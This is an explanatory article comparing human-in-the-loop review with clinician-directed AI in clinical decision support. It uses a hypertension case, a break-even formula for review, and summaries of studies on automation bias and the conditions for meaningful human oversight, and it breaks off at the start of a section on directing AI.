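# Human-in-the-loop and human-directed clinical decision support, and whether human direction will last

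## Two ways of dividing a medical decision between clinician and AI

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. Examples include a warning that two drugs interact badly and a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), in *Proposed Policy Positions*, adds that the information should arrive at an appropriate moment and that patients and carers may also use such tools. For most of its history, the software only informed clinicians, who read or ignored what it displayed and then wrote the order.

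Two newer kinds of software have made the division of labour less obvious. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. A doctor can describe a case to it and receive a list of conditions that might explain the findings. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as the patient record. It may look up the last blood results, find that one is missing, and draft a request for the test and a message to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that drafting orders for a clinician to approve is a lesser degree of agency than placing an order alone. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* made a similar distinction, unprompted, between consulting a tool and handing over part of a workflow to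 it.

Medicine has had a version of this argument before. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program of several hundred if-then rules that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, and a group in Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, which attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine. In a blinded comparison from 1979, outside experts rated MYCIN's recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists, but hospitals never used it routinely. This was partly because doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions into a machine that wasn't connected to the ward's records, and partly because of the role it gave the doctor. Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on the Pittsburgh programs, complained in 1990 that INTERNIST-1 treated the physician as someone who hands over the facts and waits for an oracle's verdict, although the physician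 knew the patient far better than any program could. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, let doctors use whichever parts of its knowledge they wanted.

### Who starts, who frames, who authorises, who can stop

That complaint was mainly about who asks and who answers, rather than accuracy, and the two main ways of joining a clinician to a modern AI system differ on the same point. In the review model, usually called human-in-the-loop, the AI proposes something for a case, and a clinician must accept, change or reject the proposal before it takes effect. In the direction model, or human-directed decision support, the clinician sets the AI's task, goal and limits, and still makes the medical decision.

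The two models differ in who starts the task and who frames it, that is, who decides which problem needs solving and what would count as a good answer. In the review model, the software typically does both, and the clinician authorises the result or stops it by refusing. In the direction model, the clinician starts and frames the task, authorises the action and can stop it. Both models therefore include case-specific authorisation, which is a clinician's informed approval of one action for one patient before anyone or anything carries it out.

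Published checklists contain parts of the same test. AMIA includes "who initiates the prompt" among the things to settle when AI is used in bedside care, and *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting who sets goals, who approves high-risk actions, who overrides the system and who remains accountable. In practice, the review model is spreading. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI, in work that ranges from lung X-rays to messages for patients. The research project Shared CAIRE studied a version in which the AI deals with the patient outside the consultation room and the clinician approves or vetoes the outcome later, so the AI has already framed the case when the clinician first sees it.

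Two rates measure how well a clinician reviews an AI's proposals. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the clinician corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct proposals that the clinician replaces with a wrong decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. Both rates cover only how the clinician responds to a proposal, so they don't measure whether the AI was working on the right problem.

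### One patient with high blood pressure

Suppose a 61-year-old woman's blood pressure at home averages 158/94, although she takes a full dose of amlodipine, a common first drug for high blood pressure. She had a gout attack last year. Six weeks ago she began buying ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but nobody has entered it in her record.

Under the review model, software at her clinic searches the records overnight for patients above their target and finds her. A language model then drafts a proposal to add a second drug, lisinopril, at 10 mg a day, and to test her potassium and kidney function two weeks later. Her doctor opens the proposal in the morning, among many others, and can accept, edit or reject it. The proposal is sound given what is in the record. But it presents her problem as too little medicine, so a doctor who reads it will naturally consider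 whether lisinopril is a suitable second drug. The doctor has to think to ask whether the patient needs a second drug at all. If the doctor doesn't ask, the patient will take lisinopril and ibuprofen together, which can harm the kidneys.

Under the direction model, the doctor starts by asking why the patient's blood pressure is still high. She instructs an AI agent to assemble three months of home readings, check the pharmacy's records for gaps in the amlodipine, and list whatever else could be raising the pressure, including over-the-counter products. If none of that explains the readings, the agent is to set out treatment options, excluding thiazide diuretics, which can trigger gout. She tells it not to prepare an order. The agent lists painkillers near the top of the possible causes. When the doctor asks about them, the patient says she takes ibuprofen for her knee, and the doctor stops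 it. If the readings are still high a month later, the doctor will have the agent draft the lisinopril order and will sign it.

This example could also have gone the other way. A hurried doctor might have asked the agent only for a second drug, and a well-designed review system might have shown a question about painkillers beside its proposal. Human direction doesn't guarantee a better answer, but it changes where mistakes enter, because a badly framed task is now the doctor's mistake.

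Now suppose the patient is prescribed lisinopril and the clinic lets the software adjust the dose. The AI raises it from 10 to 20 to 40 mg as long as her blood pressure stays above target and her potassium stays within a limit, and it sends each change straight to the pharmacy. A pharmacist monitors the changes and can reverse any of them. This arrangement is called human-on-the-loop, meaning that the AI acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene. Proposals for specialist care mix the arrangements according to risk. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, for example, describes an agent that may monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, while other actions need a clinician's confirmation or must be handed over to a clinician.

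Autonomous clinical AI makes and carries out a care decision without a clinician reviewing that case. Here the software would diagnose the woman's high blood pressure, choose and prescribe the lisinopril, order the blood test and act on the result. A clinician would hear of her only if the software passed her case on. Such systems already exist for narrow tasks, such as renewing prescriptions in Utah, but according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, people still supervise most of what clinical agents do. Automation also leaves some work for people. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) define an automated system as including a way to escalate cases to staff, and they want hospitals to measure how much work this returns to staff.

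### Neighbouring terms, and one false friend

"Human-directed" is an even less settled term than "human-in-the-loop", which AMIA calls "widely endorsed but poorly defined". A draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted in November 2026 uses "directive" for a class of systems that is close to the opposite of the direction model. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a directive system in the draft executes a clinical action under an approved written protocol before any provider reviews it. The software that adjusts the lisinopril would fall into this class. The doctor who told her agent to prepare no order was using what the draft calls an assistive system.

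The closest term in the research literature to human-directed decision support is "AI-in-the-loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop instead. They define a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the AI makes the decision and people give it labels, corrections or advice, as when a viewer corrects a video recommender. They contrast this with a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that the acute pain matters more, or she may learn that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. Either way, she makes the decision, and the consultation would have gone ahead without the AI.

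Developers can judge a system that makes the decision itself largely by its accuracy, but they have to test a system that intervenes in a person's decision for its effect on that decision and on the patient's health. AI-in-the-loop differs from the direction model, however. Natarajan and colleagues classify systems by who holds control, and they count a physician who selects and tailors a treatment plan from AI-generated candidates as AI-in-the-loop. If systems are classified by who frames the task, that physician is much closer to a reviewer. Natarajan and colleagues also observe that the two kinds of system nest inside each other. For example, identifying drug interactions is a well-defined job that suits automation, but it is part of general diagnosis, which is not well defined.

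The term "human-in-command" comes from European policy. It is listed beside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop in the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) summarises it as high-level supervision and the power to decide when and how to use the system. In the direction model, the clinician also has that power, but uses it in treating individual patients. A hospital board that allows a blood pressure tool in some clinics and bans it in others is in command of the tool but does not direct any patient's treatment.

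*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies the person's role by what happens if they do nothing, rather than by the spatial picture of loops. The person is a gate if nothing comes out without their contribution, and Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for this case. The person is a switch, or "on the loop", if the process runs to its end by default but they can block, alter or override it. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At one step, the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves; at the next, it allows a limited time for a veto and then executes the suggestion unless the human has vetoed it. The steps look almost alike, but if the doctor is called away, the patient gets lisinopril only under the second. Utah's draft draws the legal line in the same place, so an output that goes ahead unless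 the clinician stops it does not count as having had meaningful review.

An approver is part of the process that an overseer monitors and corrects from outside, so a doctor who accepts forty proposals in a morning is one of the components that can fail. Baum and Laux define an overseer in the full sense as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and has a real ability to intervene, such as a pharmacist who audits what the clinic's doctors have been accepting. They conclude that a prepared monitor may protect patients better than an approver who only clicks to accept.

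This is partly a matter of definition. A doctor who rejects a dangerous proposal has protected the patient, whatever one calls her, and Baum and Laux accept that one person may be both approver and overseer. They have a practical worry about that arrangement, which is that running a process erodes the distance needed to criticise it. Their example is the driver of an autonomous car, who sets the destination and must be ready to take over if the car malfunctions. Someone who only monitors can lose that distance too. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has absorbed its way of assessing risk and applies it even when overriding the system. Deskilling, in which clinicians lose a skill because they have come to rely on AI for it, would weaken the check in a similar way. Where one person has to hold both roles, Baum and Laux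 suggest a second, independent layer of oversight, and software that shows the approver where her judgement departs from an outside benchmark.

The agent does nothing until the directing clinician sets the task, and no treatment follows until she signs. She can also set limits, but Baum and Laux classify limits that a person sets in advance as "anticipatory" control, a form of on-the-loop control that shapes which decisions are permissible without intervening in any one of them. If a doctor writes limits for every patient with high blood pressure and the software then prescribes within them, she influences hundreds of decisions without making any of them, which is delegation rather than direction.

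### The autonomy gradient

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is the most recent attempt to classify how clinicians and AI divide decisions. It proposes five levels, A0 to A4, and delegation is one of the two criteria that separate them. The right-hand column applies the levels to the woman with high blood pressure.

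| Level | Name | In the blood pressure example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software charts her home readings. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends lisinopril, and the doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the lisinopril order, which goes out only when the doctor signs. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It raises the dose within limits, with no approval for each change. |
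| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages her blood pressure over months and revises the plan as results arrive. |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the AI prepares something executable, but a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before it is released. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, and beyond it the AI may act without such authorisation at the time. Each level applies to a specific task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The same blood pressure software might be at A0 when it charts readings, A2 when it proposes a new drug and A3 when it adjusts an existing one.

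The review model occupies A1 and A2. The direction model can occupy A0, A1 or A2, depending on what the clinician asks for. Human-on-the-loop care begins at A3, and autonomous care belongs at A3 or A4. Neither review nor direction crosses the delegation boundary, and the gradient cannot be used to tell them apart. Liu and Liu assign levels by who may execute an action and whether a person authorises it case by case. They describe the AI's influence on the decision separately, and it does not determine the level. Two systems at A2 can therefore leave a doctor with very different amounts of control, depending on whether she posed the problem or found it in her inbox.

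*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places its critical transition where the AI goes from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. The agreement is suggestive, but both schemes are conceptual, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

Although the levels are numbered, Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and hold that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Their controls include moving a system down a level, or suspending its actions, when the conditions that justified its authority no longer hold. Poursoltan and colleagues, writing in the same month, likewise hold that the arrangements need not follow one another and that human-in-the-loop may remain the right one for many applications in the long term. By contrast, some engineers, such as Cheng and Cheng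 (2026) in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, start from the premise that designers should gradually reduce human intervention as agents become more reliable.

### What "transitional" can mean

Calling human oversight of medical AI transitional can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest prediction is that case-by-case review will end. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) already proposes ending it in part, with the AI acting alone on cases that meet agreed criteria and supporting clinicians on the rest. Cheng and Cheng suggest one way of choosing such cases, since a long run of approvals for similar actions may indicate that a decision is safe to automate. It may also indicate that clinicians approved the actions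 without reading them. Poursoltan and colleagues make this point about AI drafts that clinicians barely edit, which could reflect either an accurate model or too little scrutiny. A record of approvals therefore cannot show by itself that a decision is safe to automate. If review did end, clinicians could still choose a patient's blood pressure target, set dose limits and take back any case they wished.

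A stronger claim, and the one that most directly threatens the profession, is that clinicians' direction will end as well, so that nobody with clinical training sets the goal or the limits of a patient's care. In a framework published in August 2026, the American Medical Association insisted that doctors remain central to patient care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Doctors could remain central and still approve few decisions case by case, so this does not by itself rule out the end of review. If clinicians stopped directing care, other people might take over. The woman with high blood pressure might tell the AI herself that she would rather live with a reading of 145 than feel dizzy every morning, and a health ministry or an insurer might set the limits within which the AI could follow her preference.

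The last claim is that all human authority over care will end, so that no patient, clinician, hospital or legislature could set the aims of treatment or stop it. Proof that an AI prescribes more accurately than any doctor would be relevant to whether doctors should keep approving prescriptions, but it would give no reason to think that the patient had lost her right to refuse the lisinopril.

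## How clinicians review AI proposals, and when review helps

Whether case-by-case review should end depends first on how much good it does. A doctor who has to approve every AI proposal will correct some wrong proposals but will also change some right ones into wrong decisions. A hospital that counts only the corrections will overestimate the benefit of review.

### From the proposal to the signature

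A clinician may or may not have formed a view of the case before seeing an AI proposal. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who has already examined a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judged a nodule to be a benign cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. The endocrinologist can compare two opinions, whereas the doctor who opened the overnight proposal for lisinopril had only the software's unless she formed her own.

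Several habits of mind make it easy to skip careful review, including some that AHRQ lists and automation researchers have long studied. Once a plausible diagnosis is on the screen, a clinician is less likely to consider rarer ones. If the proposal matches what she already suspected, she may check it less thoroughly. Vigilance also tends to fall as the software improves, because someone who has seen several hundred good proposals in a row stops looking hard for a bad one. Time pressure makes these habits worse, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

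The clinician then accepts, edits or rejects the proposal. If she accepts a wrong proposal, the error reaches the patient. She can also err by rejecting a correct one, usually because she trusts her own first impression more. The two choices seldom burden her equally. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify the decision not to biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool was right.

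A clinician can also make either error while editing a proposal. A doctor might halve the dose of lisinopril and feel that she has reviewed the proposal, although the patient needed no second drug. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the replies that AI drafted for them, and they edited nearly all of those before sending. They evidently read the drafts, but a count of edits doesn't distinguish corrections from changes made for taste.

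Review works best when the mistake is visible on the page. *For the record*, a review article on software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. If the checking introduced no new errors, that is a catch rate of about 88%. The article also warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The ibuprofen was an omission of this kind, and every line of the lisinopril proposal was consistent with the record.

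### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its proposals that are right. Let *c* be the catch rate and *o* the wrongful override rate. A share *a*(1 − *o*) of all proposals starts right and survives review. A further share (1 − *a*)*c* starts wrong and the clinician corrects it. Accuracy after review is the sum:

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without review, accuracy would be *a*. Review therefore improves it only if the errors that the clinician removes, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the errors that she adds, *ao*. Dividing both sides by *o*(1 − *a*) gives the condition

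*c*/*o* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a proposal is correct, which are 4 when the AI is right 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, a clinician must be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong proposal as to replace a right one with a wrong one.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of wrong proposals and overrides 5% of correct ones. These numbers are invented, and the table applies them to 10,000 proposals.

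| AI's accuracy | Wrong proposals | Errors caught | Errors added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 84% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 40 | 495 | about 94.5% |

Review breaks even when *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *o*), which here is 0.40/0.45, or about 88.9%. This reviewer improves the results when the AI's accuracy is below that level and worsens them when it is above, although she is equally careful in every row.

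Review need not become harmful as AI improves, because the two rates can change. A doctor who has learned that a tool is nearly always right may override it less. If her wrongful override rate fell to 0.4% while she still caught 40% of the errors, she would roughly break even with a tool that is 99% accurate. But the trust that lowers her wrongful override rate (*o*) also tends to lower the share of errors she catches (*c*). If she accepts every proposal, both rates are zero, and review takes up her time without changing accuracy.

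In this formula every error counts the same, which is rarely true in medicine. Let *H* be the average harm that a catch prevents and *h* the average harm that a wrongful override causes. Review then reduces expected harm if (1 − *a*)*cH* is greater than *aoh*, or

(*c*/*o*) × (*H*/*h*) > *a*/(1 − *a*)

In the bottom row of the table, reviewers catch 40 errors and add 495, so review still prevents harm on balance if the average catch prevents more than about 12.4 times the harm that the average wrongful override causes. This is quite possible. Suppose the 40 proposals would have given pregnant women lisinopril, which can injure the fetus, and the 495 overrides each left someone on an unchanged dose for another month. Accuracy would fall by four and a half points, but patients would be safer. If the 495 included people whose doctor had dismissed a correct suspicion of cancer, review would reduce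 both accuracy and safety. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch, and it can't learn this from an overall catch rate.

Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this in a rule for checking data that software has read from documents. An entry is worth reviewing only if its probability of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *k* the cost of reviewing and *L* the loss from an error. Since 1 − *r* is the accuracy after review, the gain in accuracy has to exceed *k*/*L*. In the top row of the table the gain is four percentage points, so reviewing a proposal is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4% of the loss from an average error. The cut-off depends on the stakes and the reviewer's skill, which is a reason not to use one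 confidence threshold for a whole hospital.

### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

Few experiments report *c* and *o* directly, but one on mammograms comes close. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The catch rate, meaning how often readers chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong, was 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups were right about 80% of the time, so they wrongly overrode nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

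Because 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, *c*/*o* had to exceed 2.3 for review to improve on them. The ratio was about 1.0 for the inexperienced readers, 1.3 for the middle group and 2.6 for the most experienced, the only group above the threshold. However, no clinic would knowingly buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. At 90% accuracy the required ratio would have been 9, and with the same rates even the most experienced readers would have fallen well short of it. The suggestions were also planted, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an algorithm. They may respond differently to a tool they have used for a year.

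Experience helped those readers, and training might help too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers offered half the physicians unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and offered the other half recommendations with deliberate errors inserted in three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

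Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on their list of possible diagnoses, use of evidence and proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points on those cases. The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

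A course in AI literacy and the freedom to ignore the AI did not protect these doctors from its errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better without it. The rubric scores also don't measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors, because a physician could earn marks for sound reasoning and still reach a wrong diagnosis.

The most informative source on both rates together is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question with links to the passages it used. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, 46 physicians from 21 countries first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed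 their original choice. Across 736 decisions, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The published counts can be rearranged by who was right at the start:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
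| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Chanda and colleagues report two measures that isolate how physicians respond to a disagreement with CORA, which is what the researchers wanted to study. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's right answer, which they did in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often physicians who were right kept their own answer when CORA was wrong, which they did in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

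The catch rate and the wrongful override rate are calculated over more decisions. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, including 44 in which the physician had also made a mistake, and the final answer was right in 31 of the 92. That gives a catch rate of 34%, about half the figure for self-reliance. CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the final answer was wrong in 67 of those, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. The catch rate was therefore 3.2 times the wrongful override rate, but because CORA was right 87.5% of the time, the ratio had to exceed 7 for review to improve accuracy. Review instead lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 82.6%, although physicians still did much better with CORA than alone. The question of which comparison should matter to a hospital belongs with the trials that compare teams with AI alone.

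The bottom row of the table explains much of the shortfall. No physician who began with the same kind of failure as CORA found the right answer afterwards. In their first answers, physicians were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong, so the questions CORA missed were harder for people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model of advice-taking. If people never change an answer the AI agrees with, the catch rate is the reviewer's own accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, multiplied by the share of wrong advice she resists. For CORA that is 52% times 65%, or 34%. Even a physician who resisted all the wrong advice would have caught only about half of the errors.

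Multiple-choice questions may understate how much review can help at the bedside, where the doctor can examine the patient or ask about painkillers. Here the doctor and the software had the same few lines of text, so she could add only her knowledge of dermatology.

Physicians' decisions were strongly associated with whether they judged that the passages CORA cited supported its answer, and the association was stronger when CORA was wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 34% of the time if they judged that no citation supported it, and 76.9% of the time if they judged that at least one did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time if they saw no supporting citation, but only 34.8% of the time if they saw at least one, giving it up in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can concern the right disease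 and drug without establishing the claim beside it, and physicians did not reliably tell the difference.

Physicians' trust in citations was reasonable on average, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time where most raters found support and 65.8% where they found none. But apparent support failed as a cue in the cases reviewers are there to catch. The size of the effect is uncertain because it rests on 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparent support. The causal direction is also unclear. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

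Too little trust in AI can be a larger problem than too much. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical, on skin lesions and colonoscopy. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in more of these disagreements (21% of all cases, against 13% where it was wrong), so people lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. Efforts to reduce automation bias could have made their results worse.

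### Changing what the reviewer sees

Both rates depend on what the screen shows, so designers have tried to improve review by changing the display. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the earlier trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families.

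The physicians with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so these physicians could have caught more AI errors, wrongly overridden the AI less often, or both. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues only together. The result is also an awkward defence of human review, because the warning light came from other AI systems, which had done part of the checking before the doctor began. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it will work only if the other models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

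Asking the AI to show its reasoning is a more familiar remedy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists, randomly assigned to four groups, each diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The single-diagnosis group was 5.0 points more accurate and the list group 2.5, but neither difference was statistically significant.

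Radiologists were most likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the AI gave them a list of five. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they followed it 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was sound and 80% if it was not. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so readers stop considering others. They also conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians detect errors.

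Their figures support that conclusion when the step-by-step format is compared with the list, but hardly when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice between 25% and 31% of the time, which is no worse than the step-by-step group. Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still found an advantage for the step-by-step format, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Explanation is a partial remedy at best, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer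 more when an output is harder to check, which suggests giving reviewers something they can verify quickly, such as the potassium result itself, rather than a longer argument.

Clinicians can also give their own answer before or after they see the AI's proposal. A clinician who commits to an answer first has a view to defend, which should protect the catch rate. But people also cling to wrong answers they have committed to, as the 34% in Berger and colleagues' data suggests, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped most when they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial of ways to combine clinicians and AI in diagnosis, the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both orders improved on conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), so the evidence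 doesn't yet favour requiring the doctor to always go first.

Berger and colleagues propose removing the review step. In their hybrid confirmation tree, a clinician and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second clinician who has seen neither opinion decides. When the researchers recombined existing answers this way, the method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

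That gain in accuracy may not improve safety. The tree did better than ordinary advice when the AI was right but about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because the human tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI. The tiebreaker rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time. If a wrong AI answer in some clinic tends to mean a missed cancer, and overriding a correct one tends to mean an extra scan, the tree could be more accurate than ordinary advice and still do more harm.

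### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

All of these experiments gave the reviewer favourable conditions in at least one respect. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case and no interruptions from calls about other patients. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that ordinary practice is so different that human-in-the-loop oversight there is mostly "symbolic reassurance". They give three connected reasons: clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning an output properly; AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale that no individual clinician could; and a single, supposedly neutral reviewer is unlikely to notice some harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

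The claim about constraints can in principle be tested, and the experiments only partly support it. Catch rates of 20% to 45% are poor, but a reviewer who catches a third of dangerous errors does more than reassure people. Hospitals would have to audit decisions to find out whether the rate in a crowded clinic is nearer 30% or 3%. The viewpoint's point about workload applies most strongly in poorer countries, where clinicians may have very many patients and few diagnostic resources. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume a person is always available there, and that doing so may add to the risk.

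Abulibdeh and colleagues' argument about inequity holds even if every reviewer is diligent. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of patients overall but for only 80% of a small minority. Each doctor meets a few of those patients and sees an occasional mistake, so the pattern appears only when results are pooled, which case-by-case review does not do. They therefore want communities to have governing bodies that can suspend a harmful system, and they want liability to move from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy it. They also want clinicians to treat AI as one voice in a joint deliberation, which is closer to changing review than to replacing it.

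Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen are less pessimistic about the individual clinician in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*. They set out four conditions under which human judgement can protect patients: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it and be able to step in when something is wrong. They make the institution responsible for securing these conditions, from the purchase of a system to its retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on one person's vigilance.

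Knowledge and time directly affect the two rates. A doctor who knows that the blood pressure software has no record of a patient's over-the-counter drugs knows where to look for its errors, and she has less reason to override it on matters it handles well. Authority and the ability to intervene determine whether her judgement has any effect. A junior doctor may be sure that a proposal is wrong but need a consultant's permission to reject it, or may find that the order has already gone to the pharmacy.

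Institutions can grant some of these conditions without the others. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn hospital discharge as its test case, found that responsibility, the capacity to verify and authority could be separated. Professionals remained responsible for the final record after software took over the drafting, although the relevant knowledge was spread among bedside staff, families and earlier notes. Someone who noticed a problem could document it or pass it on but gained no control over the workflow that kept producing it. The doctor with the lisinopril proposals could likewise reject one every time she remembers to ask about ibuprofen, without being able to make the software include the question.

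## How a clinician directs AI, and where direction fails

A doctor who directs an AI system can ask the question about ibuprofen herself instead of waiting for a proposal that leaves it out. The result then depends on how well she asks, and on whether she is still directing the work after an agent has taken twenty steps without her.

### From the task to the decision

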